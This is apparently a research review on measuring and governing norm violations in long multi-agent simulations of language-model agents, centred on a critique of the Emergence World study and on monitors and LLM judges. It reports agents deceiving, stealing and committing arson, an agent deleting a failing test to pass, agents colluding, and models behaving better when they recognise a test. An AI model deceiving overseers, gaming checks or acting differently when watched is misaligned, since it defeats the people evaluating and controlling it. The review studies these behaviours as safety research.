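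The regulator did better when it could act more often. When it adjusted the norm every 50 turns, the players consumed about 600,000 units per episode, or 80% of the maximum the stock could sustain over 1,000 turns. Consumption then fell by a third around the four-thousandth training episode, which Cheang and colleagues attribute to instability in the learning. When the regulator acted only every 500 turns, consumption never reached that level, perhaps because the stock had often run low before the regulator could react. Larger fines also led to higher consumption in the long run, but letting the regulator choose the size of the fine had no noticeable benefit.

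This is weak evidence about strategic agents. The software fines every violation, so players gain nothing by hiding them, and all five players use the same learned policy. The regulator also has no interests of its own. A regulator that profited from fines might learn to set limits that players would break.

Regulators can also influence agents through reputation. *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* (Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, 2026) simulates 100 agents that can each give up 1 point so that another agent gains 10. Some always give, some never do, and some give only to agents with a good reputation. Agents gradually copy whoever is doing better. The regulator chooses how the population judges an act, for example whether refusing to help an agent with a bad reputation counts as good or bad, but it cannot give orders or impose fines. Its reward is the amount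 of cooperation.

The regulator sees only a sample of recent interactions, not the agents' strategies. With one observation per step, it could sustain cooperation from only a narrow range of starting populations. With 1,000, the range was much wider. It still failed when most agents always give or never give, probably because neither kind takes reputation into account, so changing how the population judges them has no effect. These results are preliminary, and Pires and colleagues note that more observations also make the problem harder to learn.

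### Rules or dispositions

Pierucci and colleagues argue that training cannot guarantee how a model will behave, because it may have learned a goal that its developers did not intend, and under pressure it may treat written rules as optional. They add that even agents that each behave well alone can end up colluding. They therefore think that safety research should ask which environments make compliance each agent's best choice, and treat multi-agent safety as a problem of institutional design.

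The opposing view is that agents' dispositions matter more than enforcement rules. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of agents played a contribution game before the researchers added any institution. Claude agents cooperated 100% of the time, GPT-4o 99.7%, Gemini 96%, DeepSeek 64%, Grok 16% and Qwen 0%. The first three groups had almost no defection to sanction. Gupta and colleagues also found that in the lake where fish grew back quickly, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in how long groups survived, while the mix of altruistic and selfish starting norms explained 2%.

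An experiment that changes only the rules can show that rules matter, but not whether they matter more than the agents. *Artificial Institutions* (2026), for example, found that changing only the rules of a market changed its prices, efficiency and division of gains, and concluded that researchers may wrongly attribute the effects of rules to the model. Chen's experiment varies both models and rules, and the 35 averages in the table above allow a rough comparison. Differences between models account for about 38% of the variation among these averages, differences between rules account for 27%, and the rest comes from the way particular models respond to particular rules. Neither models nor rules clearly matter more, and these shares would change with a different selection of either.

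*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) varied the visibility of behaviour and the share of reliably cooperative agents in a single game, in which cooperation normally declined from round to round. Making everybody's behaviour public slowed the decline about as much as replacing 10% of the population with reliably cooperative agents, while replacing 20% reversed the decline.

In the Cournot market, the rules mattered more than which models were paired. The average collusion tier of the six pairings ranged from 2.80 to 3.60 without governance and from 1.53 to 2.07 under the graph, so even the most collusive pairing under the graph colluded less than the least collusive one without it. This may be because all the firms were told to maximise profit and faced a detector that was hard to avoid, which gave them similar incentives whatever the model. Chen's rules left more room for interpretation,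 and the models interpreted them differently.

Some rules also work only if agents have certain dispositions. Peer reporting in the marketing and chatbot settings relies on honest agents to report dishonest ones, and no scoring formula can elicit true reports from agents that have no reason to make them. The Cournot graph avoids this problem because a program detects violations, which it can do only because all the quantities are public.

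A company that runs all its own agents can choose both the models and the rules, while the operator of an open marketplace can choose only the rules. In either case, a rule that tested well may stop working when the agents change. Chen proposes approving a rule only for a particular situation and set of models, and testing it again whenever the models, their prompts or their resources change.

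## How is safety measured over the course of a long simulation?

Researchers need a measure of how safe a whole run was so that they can retest a rule whenever the agents change. The total number of violations is a poor measure because it is not adjusted for how many agents were alive, for how long, and what they were able to do. Better measures require a log, which should record each agent's state, available actions, attempted action, whether the action succeeded, and whether it violated a norm at every step. The log should also include the level of any shared resource and the reason each agent's record ends.

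### Two worlds with 40 violations each

Suppose two simulated worlds each start with ten agents. In the first, all ten survive the full ten-day run, although a drought hits on day 5. In the second, all ten die at the end of day 4. Each world has 40 recorded violations.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving world | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
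| Collapsed world | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

An *agent-day* is one agent alive for one day. The surviving world has 100 agent-days, so its rate is 40/100 = 0.4 violations per agent-day. The collapsed world has 40 agent-days, so its rate is 40/40 = 1.0. The gap is wider over the first four days, the only days both worlds share, when the surviving world's rate is 0.25 and the collapsed world's is still 1.0.

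The table below defines the main measures. In the formulas, ν_it is 1 if agent i violates a norm at step t and 0 otherwise, T_i is the number of days agent i was alive, and c_it is 1 if agent i could violate a norm at step t. The figures for opportunities, spread and resources are further assumptions about the two worlds.

| Measure | How to compute it | Surviving world | Collapsed world |
|---|---|---|---|
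| Cumulative violations | V = Σ ν_it | 40 | 40 |
| Violations per agent-day | V / Σ T_i | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Violations per opportunity | V / Σ c_it | 40/800 = 5% | 40/400 = 10% |
| Time to first violation | earliest t with ν_it = 1 | day 1 | day 1 |
| Change between time windows | later rate minus earlier rate | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 | 1.4 − 0.6 = +0.8 |
| Recovery time after a shock | time until the rate returns to its earlier range and stays there | 3 days | no shock |
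| Spread between agents | share of V from the two worst offenders | 30/40 = 75% | 8/40 = 20% |
| State of shared resources | lowest stock / starting stock | 60% | 0% |

The change between windows is the difference between the rates in the first and second halves of each run. In the surviving world it is zero, so it does not reflect the drought at all. With windows of days 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10, the rate goes from 0.25 to 0.77 and back to 0.23. Researchers should choose the windows before they see the results and compare the same agents in each window. If the two worst offenders had starved halfway through, the later rate would have fallen even though none of the remaining agents had changed.

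Recovery time depends on how many violations a day still count as recovered. The surviving world had at most three violations a day before the drought, and it returned to that level for two days in a row starting on day 8, three days after the drought began. With a limit of two violations a day, recovery would have taken four days. If the run had ended on day 7, the log would show only that recovery takes more than two days.

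An average can also hide that a few agents do most of the harm. In *Emergence World*, two of the ten agents in the mixed population committed 216 of the 237 recorded violations. A designer would handle this differently from a population in which every agent breaks a few rules.

The state of shared resources can reveal harm that the norms don't cover. If the orchard's agents leave only one apple in each patch, they fully comply with the rule, but the apples hardly grow back.

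### Records that end early

The collapsed world's count stays at 40 only because no agents are left to commit violations. If everyone had died at the end of day 2, the count would have stopped at 12, and that world would have looked safer than the one that survived. Comparing rates over the same days avoids this problem but does not account for agents dying at different times within a world.

*Survival analysis* is a set of methods for studying the time until an event when some records end before it happens. Its basic quantity is the *hazard*, the probability that an agent that has not yet experienced the event experiences it at a given time. A record that ends before the event is *censored*. The agent counts as at risk until its record ends and is then left out of the calculation.

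Suppose a third simulated world starts with ten agents. Two of them violate a norm for the first time on day 2, two others die on day 3 with clean records, and a fifth commits its first violation on day 5. The other five reach day 10 with clean records. For each day with a first violation, the *Kaplan-Meier* method takes the share of clean, living agents that stay clean, and then multiplies these shares together. Eight of ten agents stay clean on day 2, and five of the remaining six stay clean on day 5. The chance of a clean record through day 10 is 0.8 × 5/6 = 0.67, so the chance of a violation is 33%. Dividing the three violators by all ten agents gives 30%, and leaving out the two dead agents gives 38%.

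Kaplan-Meier assumes that the dead agents would have been as likely to violate norms as the living ones. This is doubtful if hunger leads to both theft and death. The alternative is to treat death as a *competing event*, one that rules out the other. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, uses this approach for agents that may finish a task, stop safely or overstep their limits. The probability of a violation by step K is

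F(K) = Σ e_t · Π (1 − h_j),

where e_t is the hazard of a violation at step t, h_j is the hazard of any event that ends the record at step j, and the product runs over the steps before t. In the third world this gives 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.75 × 1/6) = 30%, where 0.75 is the chance that a clean agent survived day 3. So 33% estimates how many agents would violate the norm if nobody died, and 30% is the share that did so before dying.

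For the collapsed world, researchers should report the hazard of death alongside the hazard of a violation. Neither method can show what that world's agents would have done on day 5. Bouke adds that a run's end counts as ordinary censoring only if the researchers fixed the length in advance. Stopping a run because it is going badly would bias the estimate, since bad runs would have less time to accumulate violations.

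Survival analysis is practical at scale. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 trials in which a language-model agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for one twice as large. They censored the agents that never took the small reward and estimated a hazard for each step. Among agents that gave in early, 43% cited impulse or craving, compared with 16% of those that gave in late, who most often cited a weighing of costs and benefits. The same calculation applies to an agent's first norm violation, although taking a reward early is not itself a violation.

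### Opportunities and attempts

Agents that cannot break a norm, like those in the apple store that could take only one apple, lower the rate per agent-day without making a world safer. If ten such agents joined the surviving world, its rate would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 per agent-day, but its rate per opportunity would stay at 5%.

The violation rate per agent-day is the number of opportunities per agent-day times the violations per opportunity. This gives 8 × 5% = 0.4 in the surviving world and 10 × 10% = 1.0 in the collapsed one, so agents in the collapsed world had more opportunities and also violated norms at a higher rate per opportunity. Both factors are worth reporting because agents partly create their own opportunities. An agent that keeps away from its neighbour's land has few opportunities to steal, while one that stays by the fence all day can lower its rate per opportunity by stealing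 only occasionally. For obligations, an opportunity arises whenever the trigger fires for an agent that can still meet the deadline.

If a barrier blocks every violation, the rate of successful violations is zero however often the agents attempt them. Bouke therefore writes the hazard of a violation as e = a × b, where a is the probability that an agent attempts a violation and b is the probability that the environment lets it succeed. In one study he cites, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. Removing the barrier could have doubled the number of runs with a violation without any change in the agents.

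Few researchers record the data needed to measure safety over a long simulation. Bouke audited 102 safety evaluations of agents and found that only 23 distinguished blocked from successful attempts, 12 of them only partly. Seventy-nine counted agents that ran out of steps as ordinary failures. The evaluations also used 17 units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute of clock time, so their rates are not comparable.

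### What zero violations can show

If every opportunity carries the same independent probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing none in n opportunities is (1 − p)^n. For n = 1,000 and p = 0.3%, this is about 5%, so seeing no violations in 1,000 opportunities rules out rates above about 0.3% at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by n approximates this upper limit. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, uses this "rule of three" to plan its tests. Claiming a damage rate below 1% takes about 300 runs without damage.

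The strength of a clean record as evidence also depends on how rare the violation is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful answers. This result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so the test barely distinguishes between those two rates.

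Agents that share a world are not independent, because they may run on the same model, face the same shortage and copy one another. Suppose the 1,000 opportunities come from ten agents with 100 each, and the correlation between an agent's own opportunities is 0.1. A standard correction divides 1,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.1, which leaves the equivalent of about 92 independent opportunities. The clean record then rules out only rates above 3.2%. This calculation still assumes that the agents don't influence each other. If one theft could set off many more, the whole run is closer to a single observation, and ten runs without a violation rule out only a chance above 26% that a run will contain one.

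Researchers can't estimate the size of the correction from a log without violations, because it contains no information about how violations cluster. Resampling whole runs many times, a common remedy for dependent data, always gives an estimate of zero violations if the runs are clean. Unknown dependence also makes it hard to predict how a group will behave from tests on one agent. Suppose each of ten agents has a 2% chance of violating a norm during a run. The chance that at least one does so is about 18% if they are independent, but could be anywhere between 2% and 20% if they are not.

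Published results of zero often lack the information needed for such calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a 0% reported without a denominator may be a small nonzero rate rounded down. It also warns against counting tasks or repeated attempts as independent trials.

### When a language model detects the violations

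A program can find thefts in the log, but finding deception or coercion requires reading what the agents wrote. Researchers often give this job to a language model, known as a judge. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real violations it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of innocent actions it leaves alone. If the true rate is θ, the rate it reports is

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ),

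as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out. Solving for θ gives a correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with both accuracy figures estimated from a human-labelled sample. The table shows what happens to two trends if specificity stays at 95% and the researchers measure sensitivity only once, at the start.

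| | True rate | Sensitivity | Reported rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour improves: early | 10% | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Behaviour improves: late | 2% | 80% | 6.5% | 2% |
| Violations become harder to spot: early | 5% | 80% | 8.75% | 5% |
| Violations become harder to spot: late | 5% | 40% | 6.75% | 2.3% |

When behaviour improves, the true violation rate falls to a fifth but the reported rate only halves, and the correction recovers the true trend. If violations instead become harder to spot, perhaps because agents learn to phrase their lies more carefully, the reported rate falls although behaviour has not changed. The correction then turns a modest false improvement into a large one.

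*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to compare reviews of scientific papers, and explicitly assumes that the judge was equally accurate across all 65,704 pairs of comments. This assumption is hard to defend in a long simulation, where the agents, their language and their situation all change. The safest approach is for people to label samples from several points in the run, including actions that the judge did not flag.

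If a judge is weak, it may be impossible to correct the rate it reports. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the corrected rate becomes unstable when the formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is small. With a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 95%, the denominator is 0.15, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of nearly seven points in the corrected rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found a judge with about this sensitivity in a study of agents handling real transactions. The judge reported no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23, and the formula cannot recover any defects from a reported rate of zero.

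### Detecting harmful norms during a run

The measures so far describe a run after it has ended. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (multi-agent systems), proposes software that detects a harmful norm while it is forming, identifies the agents responsible and intervenes:

1. Agents send a short record of every action to a shared ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed.
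2. The software links two events if the earlier one helps to predict the later one. This is a *Granger test*, which is evidence of influence but not proof of it.
3. To share out responsibility for an event, it follows the links back to the agents' actions. A chain of n links has a weight of 0.8^n. If A's action is one link away and B's is three, their weights are 0.8 and 0.512, so A bears 61% of the responsibility and B 39%.
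4. A detector watches for a lasting rise in some indicator, such as inequality.
5. After an alarm, the software reduces the rewards of the agents most responsible. If they persist, it patches their policies to block the violating actions. It can also restrict communication between agents it suspects of colluding.

The detector is a version of *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running score

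S = max(0, S + Z − μ − δ),

where Z is the latest value of the indicator, μ its normal level and δ an allowance for noise. When S exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and resets the score. Take the daily violations in the two worlds, with μ = 2.5, δ = 0.5 and a threshold of 8. In the surviving world, S stays at 0 until the drought, then rises to 7 on day 5 and 12 on day 6, which triggers the alarm. In the collapsed world it goes from 1 to 6 to 15, so the alarm comes on day 3, a day before everyone dies.

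Alqithami tested the system in 87,480 simulated runs of two games, one about sharing a limited resource and one about contributing to a common pot. The runs covered 324 combinations of settings, with 10 to 100 learning agents, up to 10% of them adversarial. The system had fewer violations than ordinary reinforcement learning in 96% of the combinations, with a median reduction of 11.9%. The median delay between the start of an attack and the alarm was 71 steps, and for a quarter of attacks it was more than 177. When 10% of agents were adversarial and the software produced a ranking, the agent ranked as most responsible was adversarial 97% of the time.

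Several details make these results less impressive. In the resource game with 50 agents, the share of violations fell only from 75% to 63%. Patching the policies alone worked as well as the whole system, while reducing rewards alone made almost no difference, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that local penalties are enough. A simple guard that blocked unsafe actions eliminated violations and gave higher total rewards. With 500 agents, the reduction shrank to between 1.5% and 4.1%. The delay is also hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms. The design allows alarms on 5% of steps, so the detector could go off about once every 20 steps even with nothing to detect.

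The paper also offers a theorem that limits the long-run share of violations to αH / (λH − g), where α is the rate of false alarms, H the number of steps a penalty lasts, λ the penalty per step and g the most an adversary can gain. Alqithami concludes that the share stays below 1 if the total penalty, λH, exceeds the gain. But with α = 0.05 and H = 25, a total penalty that exceeds the gain by only 1 gives a limit of 1.25, which is no constraint because a share can't exceed 1 anyway.

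### Constraint drift

Compliance can fall through normative drift, but a rule can also stop working without any agent becoming less willing to follow it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, a position paper, call this *constraint drift*, the loss of a safety rule's practical force as agents pass work to one another. They list five overlapping kinds, with examples from software agents:

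- **Memory drift**: an agent's summary of the task drops or blurs the rule, so that "do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files".
- **Authority drift**: permission widens as agents delegate, and an agent that was only allowed to inspect files starts to edit them.
- **Information-flow drift**: sensitive content leaks through a channel that nobody checks, such as a message between agents.
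- **Accountability drift**: the log shows an action but not what authorised it.
- **Utility-induced drift**: an agent weakens a rule to succeed at its task, for example by deleting a failing test.

A measured violation rate depends on which channels the log covers, as the information-flow case shows. Li and colleagues replayed 4,979 recorded runs of agents handling private data. Forbidden information appeared in 27.2% of final outputs and in 68.8% of messages between agents. Filtering the final output reduced the rate for outputs to 2.9% but left the rate for messages unchanged. Measuring only outputs would have shown a large improvement, although 68.8% of runs still leaked information in at least one channel. Checking every message and every write to memory reduced that share to 5.7%.

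This supports the advice to log every channel better than it supports the proposed remedy of storing each rule as a signed record that the software checks before any critical action. In a replay, the agents cannot respond to the checks, for example by rephrasing a blocked message. The replay also tested only information flow and record-keeping, so the evidence for the other three kinds of drift is mostly examples.

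### Why one combined score hides trade-offs

Combining the measures into one number allows worlds or models to be ranked, but the ranking depends on the weights. In the resource game with 50 agents, Alqithami's system reduced violations by 17% but raised inequality in resource allocation by 11%. The combined score improves if both changes have equal weight and declines if inequality has double weight. In either case, a reader who sees only the score would not know that the allocation became less equal.

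Which world is safest can also depend on the measure. In *Emergence World*, the only world with no recorded crimes also had the most confirmed cases of deception. Averaging the two measures would make that world look moderately safe and hide both extremes.

Li and colleagues recommend reporting task success and compliance separately. In a further test on the recorded runs, they first excluded every policy that exposed too much forbidden information, then ranked the rest by usefulness. The strictest policy leaked nothing but also removed all the information agents were allowed to share. A more selective policy kept all the permitted information and leaked forbidden information in 1.7% of runs. Someone still has to set the leakage limit, but a stated limit is easier to dispute than a weight inside a formula.

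## What have long simulations of AI societies found, and does it carry over to deployed systems?

*Emergence World* is the best-documented long run of language-model agents sharing a world. Emergence AI built it and published the study in May 2026. The company ran five copies of the same town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. The towns differed only in the model behind the agents. Four towns each used one model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four.

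### Five towns with the same rules

The town has more than 40 places, and each agent has more than 120 possible actions, which the researchers call tools. About 30 tools, such as walking and sending messages, are always available. About 40 more appear when an agent's recent reasoning makes them relevant, and up to 50 depend on circumstances. For example, the software lets an agent vote only at the town hall and file a complaint only at the police station. Making violations impossible in this way is called regimentation. The rules against theft, violence and arson are not regimented, so agents can break them. Each crime has its own tool, with a description that warns the agent that the act is illegal.

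Agents also need energy, which falls constantly. Recharging it costs credits, and an agent whose energy reaches zero dies. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. It can also steal up to ten credits at a time. Agents need "influence" too. The prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to gain it, then states that physical violence is criminal.

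Some of the ten roles invite conflict as well. The "conflict mediator" has instructions to create real stakes, through "physical confrontations" if necessary. The arson tool's description limits its use to characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model that sets fire to a building in this simulation may be playing the role its prompt describes.

The agents can also govern themselves. Any proposal that wins 70% of the vote takes effect, including proposals to amend the constitution or to remove an agent permanently.

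### The eleven indicators

The researchers score each town on eleven "Agent World Indicators", which they report separately instead of combining into one score. Two measure safety, one covering crimes and the other "soft violations" such as deception. The others cover survival, voting, exploration of the town, use of tools, public writing, relationships, the economy, new laws and new tools. The table shows most of the results.

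| | Claude | Gemini | Grok | GPT-5-mini | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alive at the end | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Violations per 100 actions | 0 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 0.4 | about 1.4 |
| Confirmed deceptions | 18 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| New articles in the constitution | 32 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Public posts | 249 | 281 | 18 | 12 | 360 |
| Buildings that at least three agents visited | 88% | 94% | 65% | 24% | 100% |
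| Standard tools that at least three agents used | 73% | 77% | 56% | 21% | 82% |
| New tools that agents built | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(The mixed world's violation rate is an estimate from the figures for individual agents.)

No world did best on everything. The mixed world explored and wrote the most, although seven of its agents died. The Claude world passed the most laws, but 98% of its 332 votes were in favour, and the researchers regard an approval rate above 85% as rubber-stamping.

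### Why two worlds died out

In the GPT-5-mini world, the agents broke few rules but did very little. According to the company's post about the study, they failed to take the actions needed to survive, and all of them died within seven days. Their low violation rate is therefore weak evidence that they respected the rules.

The Grok agents were all dead within four days. Violence broke out within hours, when one agent punched another and the victim hit back, and five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day. Crime alone probably doesn't explain the collapse, because the Gemini agents broke rules at a slightly higher rate per action and all ten survived. The same starting conditions can therefore lead to collapse with one model and not with another.

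Press coverage mostly ranked the models by their total number of crimes. A *Fortune* headline (Angelo, 2026) called Claude the safest and reported 180 crimes and extinction within four days for Grok. Totals favour worlds that die early. The company's post gives 352 crimes for the mixed world, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper's figure is better because readers can see which agent did what.

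### How many of the deceptions were real

The crime indicator counts successful punches, thefts and arson attacks, but not threats or failed attempts. Deception is harder to count because lying uses the same tools as honest speech. The researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions from the five worlds and flag possible violations. They then checked each flagged deception against the database of credits, votes and actions.

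| World | Flagged | Confirmed | Declared experiments | False alarms | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 81 | 39 | 11 | 14 | 17 |

Only 39 of the 81 flags (48%) were confirmed as deceptions. In 32 of these, an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none while the ledger showed that it did. Some false alarms were true accusations. In one, a Gemini agent complained that another had stolen five credits and set a fire, and the judge flagged the complaint as a fabrication although the log confirmed it. The 17 cases that could not be checked include boasts such as an agent's claim to have rewritten the ledger, which no tool allows.

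The Claude world had the most confirmed deceptions, but its lead is uncertain. If the nine uncheckable flags in the mixed world were real lies, that world would have 21, more than Claude's 18. The judge also counted every message separately, so a false plea to five neighbours counted five times. The researchers estimate that all 29 Claude flags came from about six episodes. The rates per agent-day were also similar for Claude and Grok agents. Claude agents had 18 deceptions over 150 agent-days, or 0.12 per agent-day, while Grok agents had four over about 40 agent-days, or about 0.1.

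Agents in the Claude world had passed laws that rewarded testing claims, and in declared experiments some deliberately spread a falsehood to see how the others would respond. The researchers left these 11 cases out of the count, calling this a matter of definition. The town's norms arguably permitted the experiments, but a designer who wanted honest agents would probably object.

It is also unclear whether lying was against the rules. The researchers list deception among the prohibited acts, but they define soft violations as acts that break no explicit rule. The published prompt, constitution and tool descriptions forbid violence, theft and arson but contain no general ban on lying. The Claude agents therefore obeyed every rule that came with a clear warning, and some deceived others, which carried no such warning. This fits X's finding that models follow a written rule well when it states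 exactly what it forbids.

The timing of the deceptions is the study's best argument for long runs. All 29 of the judge's deception flags in the Claude world came after the first nine days. A one-week test would have found neither crimes nor deception there. This counts against the researchers' suggestion that the first days may be enough to predict how a world will develop, although the crime counts of the five worlds did diverge within the first week.

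The 39 confirmed deceptions are a minimum. The judge read only the first 300 characters of each action's details and lost several batches to software failures. It may also have been lenient towards the Gemini agents, because it is also a Gemini model. When the researchers separately checked vote-buying, bribery and misinformation against the database, they confirmed three lies not among the 39, one in the Gemini world and two in the mixed world. They found about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes in the Grok world alone, but could confirm only two cases of vote-buying and no completed bribes across all five worlds.

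### Does the evidence show normative drift?

The researchers compare how the same model behaved in its own world and in the mixed one, and conclude that safety is a property of the whole population of agents and not only of each model.

| Model | Agents in the mixed world | Violations per 100 actions, own world | Violations per 100 actions, mixed world | Violations in the mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
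| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 219 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 3 |

The increase among the Claude agents has attracted the most attention but has the least evidence. It rests on three of 8,168 actions, all three by one agent, Kade. On day 10, after a Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The crime indicator does not count threats, so only two of these acts were crimes by the study's own definition.

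Chance could easily explain the difference between Kade's two records. Kade committed 3 violations in 4,122 actions in the mixed world and none in 1,826 actions in the Claude world. If its rate had been the same in both, we would expect 1.3 violations in the Claude world, with a 26% chance of none.

Including the other Claude agents makes the comparison somewhat stronger, because none of the ten committed a crime in their own world. They took about 18,000 actions if all of them were as active as Kade. But Kade's three acts were a single quarrel, and at a rate of one quarrel per 8,168 actions, a Claude world would still have an 11% chance of having no quarrels.

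Even if the difference is real, Kade may not have absorbed its neighbours' norms. Nobody burned down any homes in the Claude world, so the study does not show how Claude agents would have reacted to arson. They may always have been disposed to retaliate. The company's post claims that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, but Kade's behaviour looks more like revenge on one offender. The other Claude agent, Lovely, lived beside the same arsonist and committed no violations.

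The change among the Grok agents is much larger, from 4.6 to 0.4 violations per 100 actions, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a count as low as ten violations in 2,277 actions. The researchers suggest that a well-behaved majority restrained the Grok agents. Elsewhere they describe the Claude agents in the same world as surrounded by a "high-violation majority". These descriptions contradict each other, and the counts support the first. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations, and the other eight agents committed 21 between them.

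At least two other things could explain the Grok agents' improvement. First, a punch in the Grok world usually led to a counter-punch or a theft, and three Grok agents among seven others would have had fewer chances to start such a chain. Second, the figure of 4.6 covers all ten roles, but in the mixed world Grok played only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist, while Gemini played the conflict mediator and the resource strategist. Comparing the same three roles in both worlds would be fairer, and the researchers have released the logs needed to do it.

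The researchers argue that violation rates depend on the model, not the role. They cite Kade's role, which produced 0.07 violations per 100 actions with Claude and 3.6 with Grok in its own world. But the three Gemini agents in the mixed world had rates of 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6 despite running on the same model. Either their roles mattered or small early events, such as Flora and Mira declaring each other romantic partners, sent them in different directions.

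Deaths probably account for another apparent sign of restraint, the levelling off of crime in the mixed world after a quick rise. The paper suggests that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the population had begun to restrain itself, but the company's post links the plateau to the deaths of seven agents. One of them, Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

The results therefore suggest that a model's violation rate in one population can be a poor predictor of its rate in another, but they do not identify the cause. To test whether agents pick up norms from their neighbours, researchers could add a scripted arsonist to one Claude world and a scripted law-abiding agent to another, then observe how the Claude agents treat third parties who have not harmed them. An agent that had adopted a norm of theft would steal from these third parties too, while one that was only retaliating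 would steal only from the arsonist.

### Reruns and other simulated societies

Emergence AI says that it ran each configuration several times with consistent broad outcomes, but its figures come from one run per world. If "several" means five, then five Claude worlds without a crime would show, at 95% confidence, only that the chance of any crime in a run is at most about 45%. No independent group appears to have published a rerun by early December 2026.

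A new run would also need different models to be informative about current systems. Running ten agents for 15 days is expensive, so the researchers chose cheaper models rather than each company's best, and newer models have since overtaken them. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

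Research on GovSim shows how quickly findings about particular models can go out of date. GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a much simpler society in which language-model agents share a resource they can exhaust. The original study found that only the largest and most powerful models sustained the resource, and that agents did better when they asked themselves what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

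*[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* largely reproduced the original results, including those about model size. *Reproducibility Study* tested recent small open models and confirmed that GovSim is a useful platform, but its results challenged the claim that only the largest models succeed. Larger models probably did better in the original study because they were more capable, and small models have since improved. GovSim is simple enough that other teams could rerun it with new models.

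Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, works more like a tabletop role-playing game. Agents describe in words what they want to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. This makes almost any institution easy to simulate, but the results are harder to interpret. If a saboteur or a leaked document appears in the story, the game master may have invented it because it makes a good plot. *Emergence World* avoids part of this problem because its software determines whether a theft succeeds and its ledger records the theft.

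Earlier simulations of societies were much shorter. According to Emergence AI, Stanford's Smallville ran for up to seven simulated days and Project Sid, set in Minecraft, ran for four hours. Both were about how social life develops, such as relationships in Smallville and specialised roles and religion in Project Sid. Neither compared populations running on different vendors' models.

The AI Village has run for over a year, much longer than *Emergence World*. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The project began with four agents, which had a shared goal, their own virtual computers and a group chat. This setup resembles real office work more than a simulated town with an arson tool does. But the project is a single run with no parallel world for comparison, so it can suggest causes but not isolate them.

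### Agents that recognise a test

Simulations are a poor guide to deployment if models behave differently when they recognise a test, and there is good evidence that many now do. The clearest example is Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier version of the model in *Emergence World*. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model called out the test or refused to continue about 13% of the time, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, misbehaviour increased in some cases, although the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors.

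Other models show the same pattern. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced that behaviour. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a lot about the test environment. METR warned that if future models misbehave much less, they may only have learned to avoid detection.

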